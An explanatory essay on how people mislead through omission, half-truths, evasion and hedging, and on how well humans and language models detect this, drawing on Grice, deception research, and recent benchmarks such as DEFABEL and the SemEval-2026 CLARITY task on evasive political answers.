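# Can language models detect strategic omission and hedged testimony in source material?

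## How people mislead without lying

Strategic omission is leaving out a relevant fact to influence what a reader believes or does. Hedged testimony is an account whose author weakens their commitment to it with phrases such as "to my knowledge" or "possibly". Both appear where people answer for what they have done, including in inspection reports, company filings, court evidence, scientific papers and political interviews. Both can mislead without a false statement, so a reader who checks every sentence and finds it accurate can still reach the wrong conclusion.

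People increasingly use large language models to do this reading. A company may ask a model to summarise a supplier's safety record, or a regulator may use one to sift thousands of disclosures. Whether the model notices what an author has left out or blurred depends on both the model and the author's method, because some ways of misleading leave traces in the wording while others leave none anywhere in the document.

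### One inspection, six answers

Suppose a plant tested its twelve safety valves in March. Ten passed and two failed. An inspector asks the plant manager whether all twelve passed.

She could lie and say, "Yes, all twelve passed." *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The inspector cannot detect the lie from her words alone, and needs the test log, a witness, or another statement that conflicts with hers.

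"All twelve valves completed their March tests" is a half-truth, accurate as worded but misleading because context is missing. A close reader can notice that completing a test is not the same as passing it, but would need the log to find out whether the valves passed. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define "paltering" as the active use of truthful statements to mislead. Their opening example is Bill Clinton, who told the interviewer Jim Lehrer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense kept the sentence accurate.

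The manager might instead reply, "We follow the manufacturer's test schedule to the letter." This is an evasion, a reply that does not supply what the question asked for, whether or not it is true. A reader needs the question to notice it, so a summary that kept only her answer would remove the evidence. The "completed" reply is an evasion too, so the categories overlap, but a half-truth can also answer the question directly. PhilPapers' *lying vs misleading* retells a story in which pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them.

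A hedge is harder to judge because the same words can be honest or deceptive. Suppose the manager says, "To my knowledge, all twelve passed," when the log shows otherwise. If she has read the log, she is lying despite the hedge. If a technician told her that all was well, she is honestly mistaken and the hedge is appropriate. If she avoided reading the log so that she could say this, she is describing her knowledge accurately in order to mislead. To tell these cases apart, the inspector needs evidence of what she had seen and when.

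She could also disclose the result but present it as good news: "March testing confirmed the strength of our valve programme, with an 83 per cent pass rate." The figure is correct, but this is spin, reporting that presents results as more favourable than the data support. The reader needs a standard to judge the figure against, because two failures in twelve may be tolerable for garden taps but alarming for safety valves.

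Finally, the manager may write an annual maintenance report that describes new pumps and staff training but never mentions the March inspection. No sentence looks suspect, so the reader has to learn of the inspection elsewhere, whether from the test schedule, last year's report with its section on valves, or a reference record, which is a fuller account to compare the document with.

American securities law distinguishes these last possibilities from the half-truth. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3 per cent. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5 per cent cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, to apply by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were contracting for less storage, its share price fell 41 per cent, and an investor sued. In *Macquarie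 Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions, because it requires a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* quotes the Court's illustration, in which a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, and a child who tells them he "had dessert" has told a half-truth. The ruling concerns who may sue, and regulators can still enforce disclosure duties directly. But the same difference matters to anyone who reads for deception, because only a half-truth gives the reader a sentence to question.

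### Why a true answer can mislead

The usual explanation begins with the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in conversation normally expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He sorted the expectation into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
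- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Because hearers rely on the maxims, they infer more than the words state. In Grice's example, a man is asked how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. He answers that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The man hasn't said that his friend is dishonest, but the hearer looks for a reason the remark would be relevant and may well conclude that he is. Grice called this kind of unstated content an implicature.

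The inspector reasons in the same way about the valves. He asked whether they passed, and the manager replied that they completed their tests. If she is cooperating, her reply is relevant to his question and complete enough to settle it, and she would have mentioned any failures she knew of. He therefore concludes that the valves passed. Each step is reasonable, but he has inferred something false from a true statement.

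Grice listed several ways a speaker can fail to fulfil a maxim. One is to flout it so openly that the hearer looks for a hidden meaning, as with irony. Another is to violate it quietly, and Grice remarked that a speaker who does this will in some cases "be liable to mislead". In 1992 the communication scholar Steven McCornack built on that remark in Information Manipulation Theory, which treats deceptive messages as covert violations of the maxims. The manager's lie violates quality, her silence about the two failures violates quantity, and her talk of the test schedule violates relation. If she had called the March results "broadly in line with expectations", the vagueness would have violated manner.

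When McCornack ran his experiment, researchers generally told participants either to lie or to tell the truth. According to Surf Wiki's *Information manipulation theory*, he instead put people in situations that had led others to lie, asked what they would say, and found that the typical message mixed true and false elements. Srour gives a real example of such mixing in *The General Theory of Deception*. In 1993 the French president François Mitterrand faced accusations, later confirmed, that he had ordered illegal wiretaps during his first term. He told a journalist that the presidential palace "is not wiretapping anything", and added, "I do not know, by the way, how to perform wiretapping." The first remark is about the present rather than his first term, and the second, which may well have been true, has no bearing on whether he gave the order.

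Markowitz and Levine (2026) note in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* that information manipulation theory predicts omission is the most common means of deception, but that the theory explains how people produce deceptive speech and was never meant as a way to detect it. The first version made almost no testable predictions, and McCornack later conceded that it "was not a theory". McCornack, Morrison and colleagues (2014) replaced it with *Information Manipulation Theory 2*, which has eleven falsifiable propositions and describes deception as problem-solving by speakers who want a quick, workable way out of an awkward situation. On that view, omission should be common because leaving out a fact takes less work than inventing one.

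The prediction is less settled than its frequent repetition suggests. *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (Morrison et al., 2026) was the first published formal test of the revised theory. In its data from two institutions, falsehoods were more frequent than violations of manner, which were more frequent than violations of relation. Speakers were more likely to falsify a piece of information the more awkward it was. But the ranking leaves out violations of quantity, so it cannot show that omission comes first. In an older study described by Surf Wiki, people recorded an important conversation and then reviewed what they had said. They classed 61.5 per cent of their utterances as less than completely honest, a figure that combines secrets and half-truths with lies. Self-report helps here because an outside coder cannot identify an omission without knowing what the speaker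 knew.

Critics have also objected that the theory focuses on the broken maxim and neglects the false implicature that results. This matters for detecting deception because a missing fact misleads only readers who fill the gap wrongly, and readers differ. When researchers repeated McCornack's early experiments in Hong Kong, participants considered violations of quality and relevance deceptive, but not violations of quantity or manner.

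### False, misleading, intended

Whether a statement is false, whether it misleads, and whether its author meant it to mislead are separate questions that are easy to confuse, and the valve example shows how their answers can differ. A clerk who misreads the log and reports twelve passes makes a false statement and misleads the inspector without meaning to. A new employee who writes that all twelve valves "completed their tests", without thinking about how it will sound, also misleads him unintentionally, but with a true statement. A manager who wrongly believes that every valve passed, but reports two failures to get money for replacements, means to deceive. Her statement is still true, because two valves did fail, and it gives the inspector a more accurate count than her own.

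The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of this last pattern from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner under interrogation believes that his comrade is hiding with cousins, but tells the guards that the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, even though what he said was true and he deceived nobody about where his comrade was.

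*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) applies this reasoning to automatic detection. It defines deception as a mismatch between what writers claim and what they believe, regardless of the facts. Someone who believes the Sun circles the Earth but writes the opposite to seem informed is therefore being deceptive, even though the sentence is correct, while someone who sincerely repeats an error is not. A system that only checks facts would misclassify both. The researchers collected texts labelled this way in a set of corpora named DEFABEL, and the detectors they tested on them performed close to chance.

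The definition fits half-truths less well, though. The manager believes that the valves completed their tests, and she says so. Her claim conflicts with her beliefs only if it includes what she led the inspector to infer. Some philosophers count deliberately implying something false as lying, but the traditional definition does not. A dataset that compares stated claims with stated beliefs will therefore capture lies better than it captures more careful forms of misleading.

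Leaving people ignorant by omission is not obviously the same as deceiving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts not knowing the capital of Estonia with wrongly believing that it is Riga. Someone who reads the annual maintenance report and never thinks about valves is only ignorant, but someone who assumes the report would have mentioned any failure wrongly believes there was none. The manager may have counted on that assumption.

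### Innocent gaps and honest hedges

Grice's scheme also explains why many omissions and hedges are harmless. Under the maxims, speakers should be brief and give no more information than the purpose requires, so even an honest document leaves out most of what its author knows. A two-page summary for the board, for example, may omit the valve tests because it doesn't cover any tests.

Confidentiality is another reason people withhold information. Grice allowed for speakers who opt out openly, as in "my lips are sealed". A manager whose lawyers have told her not to discuss a pending investigation might say that she can't discuss it, which misleads nobody. If the same instruction leads her to cut a paragraph from a written report, the reader sees no sign that anything was removed.

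People hedge when they are unsure. Sometimes a speaker cannot answer a question fully without going beyond the evidence, which Grice described as a clash between the maxims of quantity and quality. If the laboratory has returned ten results and two are outstanding, "no failures so far, as far as I know" is the most accurate answer the manager can give. But hedging also appears in the lists of supposed cues to lying that Velutharambath and colleagues review, on the theory that liars use indirect language to protect themselves. A detector that treats hedges as suspicious will therefore penalise careful speakers.

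Strategic omission differs from ordinary omission in its purpose, which the text rarely shows. Under economists' theory of disclosure, a reader can treat some silences as a sign of bad news, but only by making assumptions about what the source knows and could have revealed.

### How studies score a detector

Innocent cases also affect the arithmetic, because they usually outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 replies like the manager's, and 50 are deceptive. The base rate, the share of statements that are deceptive, is 5 per cent. One judge calls every reply honest. A second flags 40 of the 50 deceptive replies and 95 of the 950 honest ones.

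| | Calls everything honest | Flags 135 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 95% | 89.5% |
| Truth bias (share of replies judged honest) | 100% | 86.5% |
| Deceptive replies caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms (honest replies flagged) | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The useless judge has the higher accuracy. For this reason, Markowitz and Levine distinguish accuracy on truthful statements from accuracy on deceptive ones. They also treat truth bias, the probability of judging a message true regardless of whether it is, as a separate quantity. A judge that leans towards calling messages deceptive is lie-biased. Discriminability is how well a judge separates deceptive from honest statements, apart from either bias. The first judge has no discriminability, while the second has some, since it flags 80 per cent of deceptive replies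 and 10 per cent of honest ones.

Macro-F1 corrects for the imbalance in another way. Each category gets an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the judge's labels for that category that are right and recall is the share of true cases the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so the category with 50 deceptive replies counts as much as the one with 950 honest replies.

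Even the better judge is right in only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30 per cent. If it judged 1,000 replies, half of them deceptive, with the same rates of detection and false alarm, 400 of its 450 flags would be correct, or 89 per cent. Deception experiments often use a far higher proportion of lies than everyday communication contains, so most of the people a detector flags in a real inspection can be honest, even if it looked dependable in the laboratory.

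## Judging truthfulness from wording alone

In the simplest form of the reading task, a judge sees one statement and has nothing to compare it with. An inspector would be in this position if she had the valve manager's answer but no test log or second witness. Psychologists have tested people this way for decades, and researchers now test language models in similar ways, often with the same statements.

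### What people can do unaided

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that police officers and other professionals do not do significantly better than the public.

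*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) reviewed 158 possible cues to lying. Most had no link with lying, and the rest generally had weak ones. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes the theory that people judge badly because they rely on a false stereotype of how liars behave. But correcting the stereotype helps only if liars really do behave differently, and the known differences are small.

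According to the communication scholar Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people miss more lies than truths because they passively believe what they hear until something triggers suspicion, such as an inconsistency, a possible hidden goal or a warning from a third party. This usually serves them well, because most communication is honest and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. On Levine's account, the best ways to catch a lie are outside evidence and a confession, neither of which is available to a judge who has only the wording.

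Aldert Vrij and other psychologists reply that structured methods can bring out cues that casual judges miss. In content analysis, trained coders score a transcript for features that an account of a remembered event should have, such as sights, places and times. In the verifiability approach, they count checkable details, on the theory that liars avoid them. The cognitive-load approach makes the interview mentally harder to increase the strain of lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses that put accuracy at 70 per cent for content analysis and 71 per cent for the cognitive-load approach, compared with 56 per cent for standard interviews. Counting verifiable details alone gives about 60 per cent.

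Those figures are probably somewhat too high. Researchers have often validated the manual methods on small samples and measured accuracy on the same statements they used to set the scoring rule. Levine and two co-authors also published a critique of the cognitive-load evidence in 2018. Methods that depend on questioning are also of little use to someone reading a finished report, who cannot ask its author unexpected questions.

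### Measuring skill apart from suspicion

A statistic called d-prime measures discriminability. Suppose a judge gives every statement a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. The scores of honest statements form one bell curve and those of deceptive statements form another. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A warier judge lowers the cut-off and flags more statements of both kinds, but d-prime stays the same.

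The calculation needs only the share of lies caught (H) and the share of honest statements flagged (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Bond and DePaulo's judges caught 47 per cent of lies and mistook 39 per cent of truths for lies. Their d-prime is therefore z(47%) − z(39%), which is −0.08 − (−0.28), or 0.20.

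A judge who cannot tell lies from truths at all has a d-prime of 0. A judge with a d-prime of 1 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 69 per cent of the time on an even mix of lies and truths. The better of the two judges in the regulator example has a d-prime of 2.1.

### Giving models a theory of lying

Models looked credulous in early tests. In 2024, Markowitz and Hancock found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard were about as accurate as people but called nearly everything true, even when prompted to be suspicious. In 2025, Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini 1.5 Flash's bias depended on the material. It tended to believe people who described their friends but disbelieve people on video who denied cheating in a game.

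Markowitz and Levine followed this in August 2026 with a much larger experiment. They took 700 statements from five published datasets, which contained hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged every statement.

The experiment's main purpose was to find out whether a theory of deception would help the models judge statements. The researchers tested seven theories, including truth-default theory, the verifiability approach and information manipulation theory. In each run, a system prompt gave the model one theory's core principles. In half of the runs, a search tool also gave the model the six most relevant passages from that theory's main publications. Seven theories, four models and two kinds of run produced 56 verdicts on each statement,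 or 39,200 in all.

Overall accuracy was 54.6 per cent, and the models judged 58.3 per cent of statements truthful. The retrieved passages made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5 per cent with them and 54.6 per cent without. The share of statements judged truthful varied widely with the choice of theory, from 32.2 per cent under the verifiability approach to 88.1 per cent under truth-default theory. Accuracy varied less, from 50.9 per cent under a theory that treats deception as a two-way exchange to 58.8 per cent under one that expects honest accounts to contain more details and complications. Because even the runs without passages included a summary of some theory, the experiment does not show how often the models would judge statements truthful without one.

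The researchers aimed for an even split of truths and lies, but some datasets contained few lies, and the final sample had 416 honest statements and 284 deceptive ones. According to the published rates for each class, the models caught about 45 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 39 per cent of honest statements, for a d-prime of about 0.16. If the split had been even, the two headline figures would imply rates of about 46 and 37 per cent, for a d-prime of 0.24. A program that answered "truthful" every time would have been right 59.4 per cent of the time, more often than the models were under any of the seven theories.

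The pooled figure also hides large differences between datasets. The table below shows each dataset's average accuracy, followed by the lowest and highest results among the seven theories. The d-prime values come from the published rates, averaged over the runs with and without retrieved passages.

| Statements | Honest / deceptive | Average accuracy | Accuracy by theory | d-prime by theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
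| Hotel reviews | 100 / 100 | 61% | 52% to 69% | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Court testimony | 60 / 61 | 61% | 57% to 63% | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Opinions about friends | 100 / 100 | 52% | 51% to 53% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cheating interviews, both speakers | 62 / 5 | 52% | 39% to 70% | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Cheating interviews, one speaker | 94 / 18 | 43% | 31% to 74% | −0.2 to 0.0 |

The last row is the clearest warning against relying on accuracy. Truth-default theory produced 74 per cent and the verifiability approach 31 per cent, yet under both the models had no ability to tell the liars from the honest students. Most of the students were honest, so a theory that encouraged belief scored well and one that encouraged doubt scored badly. In the hotel reviews, d-prime was close to 1 whichever theory the models used. The theories mainly moved the cut-off, while the material largely determined how well the models could separate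 lies from truths. (The row for interviews with both speakers rests on only five lies, so its figures could easily be luck.)

This also explains why the pooled d-prime is so low. The one-speaker cheating interviews contained many honest statements and few lies, and under most theories the models tended to judge statements in them as lies. Including these interviews in the pool raises the overall share of honest statements flagged as lies.

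Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge statements truthful. It and DeepSeek V4 Flash appear to be the newest models tested in this way. It is not known whether the stronger models released since then do better.

### Recording what the writer believed

In datasets like these, a statement's label is based on an instruction to lie, a court verdict or the text's source. To build the DEFABEL corpora, Velutharambath and colleagues instead asked the writers directly.

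For the first corpus, German speakers wrote arguments for statements based on common misconceptions, such as the claim that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. They had to argue in favour of each statement whether or not they agreed with it, and afterwards reported what they believed. Of the 1,031 texts, 643 contradicted their writers' beliefs and so counted as deceptive.

The researchers then saw a flaw in this procedure. People who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it, so a belief reported afterwards may differ from the one they held while writing. For the next two corpora, each participant looked at ten statements, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments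 and said that the texts would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 texts in German and 804 in English, half of them deceptive.

The team measured features that earlier research had linked to lying: fewer first-person pronouns, more negative emotion, simpler sentences, a narrower vocabulary, less detail about place and time, and more hedges. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three corpora.

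Some wording features correlated with truthfulness in four older English datasets, but weakly and inconsistently. Higher scores on a standard software measure of "authentic" language were associated with honesty in opinions about controversial issues but with deception in accounts of people's plans. Varied vocabulary, supposedly a sign of honesty, was more common in the deceptive texts in three datasets.

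Classifiers built on the measured features, smaller language models fine-tuned on labelled examples, and general-purpose models given only a prompt all performed close to chance on DEFABEL. On topics absent from the training data, results for the first corpus were worse than random guessing. On one of the older opinion datasets, by contrast, the trained systems reached F1 scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

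The simplest prompt told models that a writer might hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 14B and GPT-4o-mini still labelled most DEFABEL texts truthful. In four sample texts about camels, two writers argued that the humps store fat and two that they store water. One writer on each side was arguing against their own belief. Mistral judged all four texts truthful, and its explanations presented both claims as correct. It seems to have accepted whatever a confident writer asserted, without checking the facts or considering whether the writer believed it.

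Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason through the text before giving a verdict, pushed the smaller models the other way, so that they labelled more texts deceptive, Mistral most of all. In the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, this effect largely disappeared and the truth bias returned with every type of prompt. The smaller models' best F1 scores on DEFABEL across the prompt variants were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from a score of 0.73 that came largely from calling everything deceptive. As with Markowitz and Levine's theories, changing the instructions shifted the models' bias but did little to improve their ability to detect deception.

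These results may not fully apply to a dishonest plant manager. A person who argues an assigned side is more like a debater than a liar, and Velutharambath and colleagues themselves suggest that persuasive writing may mask cues that other lies would leave. The topics were also impersonal, and nobody risked a job or a prosecution. DEFABEL shows that people can write against their beliefs without leaving a trace that current methods detect, but it doesn't rule out traces in a frightened witness's account of a recent event.

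### Where the high scores come from

Some research has found much better results. The 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues covers 289 reports on automated lie detection from text. Its meta-analysis of 3,653 classifiers gives an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent on an even mix of truthful and deceptive texts, or a d-prime of about 1.3 for an unbiased judge. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.55 per cent accuracy with GPT-4o on transcripts from real trials. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5 model on labelled statements and beat earlier benchmarks on opinions, memories and plans.

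Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that such scores largely reflect how researchers collected the data. If the honest and deceptive texts differ in some way unrelated to honesty, a model can learn that difference and appear to detect lies.

The hotel reviews fit this explanation well. The honest ones came from travel websites such as TripAdvisor, while paid crowd workers wrote the fake ones. The two groups of writers differ in whether they visited the hotel, but also in why they wrote and for whom. This collection matters because about a quarter of the reports in the 2026 review used it.

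Fake hotel reviews were recognisable in Miah and colleagues' study. When they retrieved the ten labelled examples most similar to a fake review, about seven were also fake. For trial transcripts and opinions about friends, only about half of the retrieved examples had the same label as the text being judged, as expected by chance. When they trained Llama 3.1 on each dataset separately, it reached 92 per cent on hotel reviews but only 58 per cent on opinions about friends, where the same speakers had supplied both the truths and the lies.

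The trial result has different problems. The dataset has 121 clips, so sampling error alone is about seven percentage points in either direction. GPT-4o's prompt also included labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the clip. With randomly chosen examples, it scored 72 per cent. Markowitz and Levine's models, which were given no labelled examples, averaged 61 per cent on the same trials.

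The labels are also doubtful. A guilty verdict marks testimony as deceptive, and an acquittal or exoneration marks it as truthful, so an honest defendant who was wrongly convicted counts as a liar. Since the court heard the testimony before deciding, a model could match the labels by reacting to a witness as a jury would, even when the jury was wrong.

The models' stated reasons also don't carry over well from one setting to another. When Llama 3.1 cited vagueness, it was right in 11 of 14 trial clips but only 5 of 16 descriptions of friends, where it called all 16 speakers deceptive. One of those speakers said that she and her friends stopped seeing somebody because of "that whole reason", without explaining what it was, as people do in ordinary conversation.

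A model that has learned something general about lying should succeed on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on. Loconte and colleagues (2023) tested this by training FLAN-T5 on two of their three datasets and testing it on the third. They reported state-of-the-art results only for their other two set-ups, which drew training and test statements from the same datasets. Transfer may be hard because the signs of lying vary with the subject. Concrete words were more typical of honest statements about plans but of deceptive statements about opinions, so a rule learned from one would mislead on the other.

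The wider literature supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. In the 2026 meta-analysis, predicted accuracy was 80.5 per cent for data from online experiments and 62 per cent for data from offline ones. Larger online training sets might explain part of that gap, and the offline estimate is very uncertain. Only 12 per cent of the 289 reports used fully verifiable statements. Large language models, mostly used through prompts, did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical classifiers.

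Some evidence counts against this explanation. Classifiers lost less than five points of accuracy on average when moved to a different dataset, although in individual studies they have fallen to chance. If every dataset had its own unrelated quirks, the average loss should be much larger. Loconte and colleagues (2025) also cite work on transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions. Trained classifiers reached 69 to 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 for lay judges and 59 for experts, so the wording contained a signal that people missed.

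The hotel-review problem, in which different people supply the truths and the lies, cannot explain why FLAN-T5 did well on the opinions dataset, because each person in it wrote both honest and deceptive opinions. The result may instead reflect effort. The honest opinions averaged 67 words and the deceptive ones 51, as if people had less to say for views they did not hold. DEFABEL's writers expected a bonus for being convincing on either side, and the difference between their honest and deceptive texts almost disappeared. If so, classifiers catch people who lie carelessly, and a company statement that several managers and a lawyer have revised is unlikely to be careless.

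Most of this research also concerns invented content. Of the reports in the 2026 review, 64 per cent studied fabrication, and the review calls for more work on subtler forms of deception, such as omissions and lies embedded in true accounts. The plant manager invents nothing when she says that all twelve valves "completed their March tests", so a classifier trained on fake reviews and made-up memories has had little chance to learn what is wrong with her answer.

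## Recognising answers that avoid the question

A reader who has the inspector's question as well as the manager's answer can see what information the inspector wanted and check whether the answer contains it. This check doesn't require the test log or any theory of how liars write.

Evasion is easier to study than lying because researchers can label it from the transcript alone, without staged lies, court verdicts or questionnaires about belief. They can therefore use real exchanges with politicians and executives who had something to lose.

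### The Zurich account

Samuel Bronston owned a film company that sought an arrangement with its creditors in 1964. At a hearing two years later, a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and more than $180,000 had passed through it.

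A jury convicted Bronston of perjury and an appeals court upheld the verdict, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger accepted that Bronston's answer implied he had never had a personal account, and that he may have intended that implication. In a footnote, Burger explained the inference much as Grice would have, saying the lawyer may have assumed that Bronston mentioned the company's account because he had none of his own. But the perjury statute covers only what a witness states, not what he implies.

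The Court said it was up to the lawyer to notice that the answer did not match the question and to ask another, which would have settled the matter. Burger added that earnest witnesses also give unresponsive answers, because they misunderstand a question or are too anxious to answer it directly. If an unresponsive answer could amount to perjury, juries would have to guess which witnesses had meant to mislead, and the risk of prosecution might discourage people from testifying.

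The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who entered a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, said five. Burger thought this was a poor comparison because "five times" answers the question and gives the questioner nothing to notice. A reader who checks each answer against its question can see that Bronston spoke about his company instead of himself, but can't see that the shopper understated the number of visits.

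The Court's remedy also depends on the questioner being present to press the witness, so it is unavailable to someone who reads the transcript a year later or receives a written reply. At that stage, a model that flags the answer can at most show an investigator which question to ask again.

### Presidents and their interviewers

Researchers catalogued evasions long before they could use language models to find them. In 1993 Peter Bull and Kate Mayer identified 43 techniques that politicians use to avoid answering interviewers. Steven Clayman later distinguished overt evasion, where the speaker openly refuses to answer, from covert evasion, where the speaker only appears to answer.

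In *I Never Said That*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of analysis into a test for language models. With ChatGPT and human annotators, they divided interviews with American presidents into single questions and answers and labelled each pair. This material became the basis of CLARITY, a competition within SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Teams had 3,448 labelled pairs for training and 308 for development, and the organisers ranked the teams on another 237 with hidden labels.

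Each answer belongs to one of three clarity levels, which divide into nine types. The table applies them to the inspector's question, "Did all twelve valves pass?"

| Clarity level | Type | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "No, two failed." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "We've already ordered two replacements." |
| Ambivalent | General | "We hold our valves to the highest standard." |
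| Ambivalent | Partial | "We'll replace any failed valve by June." (He had also asked about replacements.) |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Let me tell you about our new pumps." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "The last contractor left us with poor valves." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I can't discuss test results." |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | "I haven't seen the results." |
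| Clear non-reply | Asking for clarification | "Do you mean the March tests?" |

These labels do not always correspond to evasion. An implicit reply counts as ambivalent even though it may tell the questioner exactly what they wanted to know, and "I haven't seen the results" may be the most informative thing an honest manager can say.

People also disagree about the labels. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

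κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement between annotators and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the original dataset, kappa was 0.64 for the three levels and 0.48 for the nine types. Annotators disagreed about where ambivalence begins, but they almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97).

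For this reason the organisers did not insist on one right answer for the nine types. Three annotators labelled each test answer independently, and a system earned credit if it matched any of them. The rule respects real ambiguity, but it is lenient. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, tested GPT-5.2 on the 308 development pairs and found that 48 per cent of its labels matched at least one annotator. When they scored the same labels against each annotator separately, its macro-F1 averaged 0.36. (Macro-F1 also gives rare types extra weight, so leniency explains only part of the difference.)

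The best system reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three clarity levels. The median of the 41 scores on the final leaderboard was 0.75, although *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) gives it as 0.72. A program that labelled every answer ambivalent would have scored 0.22.

Telling the nine types apart was much harder. The best system scored 0.68, which only matched the organisers' baseline, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The median score of the 33 listed entries was 0.45. The overview's text gives a median of about 0.52, but for only 19 teams.

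### What the best systems did

The TeleAI team came first on both tasks by classifying answers in stages. A language model first classified each answer as a refusal, a claim of ignorance, a request for clarification or something else, and reported its confidence. If its confidence in one of the three kinds of non-reply was low, it classified the answer again with a prompt that explained how people confuse the likely labels and gave borderline examples. A separate stage sorted all other answers into the remaining six types. For the clarity task, TeleAI converted each type into its clarity level.

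Predicting the type of answer first helps partly because many errors about type don't change the clarity level. A model that mistakes dodging for deflection has the type wrong but the level right. In Tzouvaras and colleagues' system, 58.5 per cent of errors about type left the level correct. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Sage and Greco found little difference between predicting the type first and predicting the level directly when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller model. Prompted models may benefit more from reading the definitions of the types. Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, raised GPT-5's score on the development set from 0.64 to 0.72 by adding descriptions of the nine types to a prompt that asked only for the clarity level.

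Turk and colleagues also varied how much of the question they gave the models. Interviewers often ask several things at once, and the dataset splits these into separate items. Language models scored nearly five points higher on average when the prompt included the interviewer's whole turn. The choice of model mattered more, with average scores across prompts ranging from 0.32 to 0.62.

*AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes the runner-up system, which rechecked uncertain verdicts. It tested whether reasonable readers could disagree about what an answer first labelled clear had said, and whether the first substantive sentence of an answer first labelled ambivalent had settled the question. With GLM-4.7, the two checks raised macro-F1 on the development set from 0.56 to 0.73, while accuracy fell from 78 to 75 per cent. Two-thirds of the development answers were ambivalent,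 so the first pass could achieve high accuracy even if it chose that label too often.

Tzouvaras and colleagues combined votes from Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, and switched Gemini's vote to "ambivalent" when it had written at length and Grok's five attempts disagreed. That raised their score on the hidden test from 0.81 to 0.85. Having the models debate the development-set cases they disagreed on corrected eight verdicts but made eight correct ones wrong.

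Elaborate procedures improved scores considerably here. In the official ranking, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt and no examples scored 0.74 on clarity and 0.50 on the nine types.

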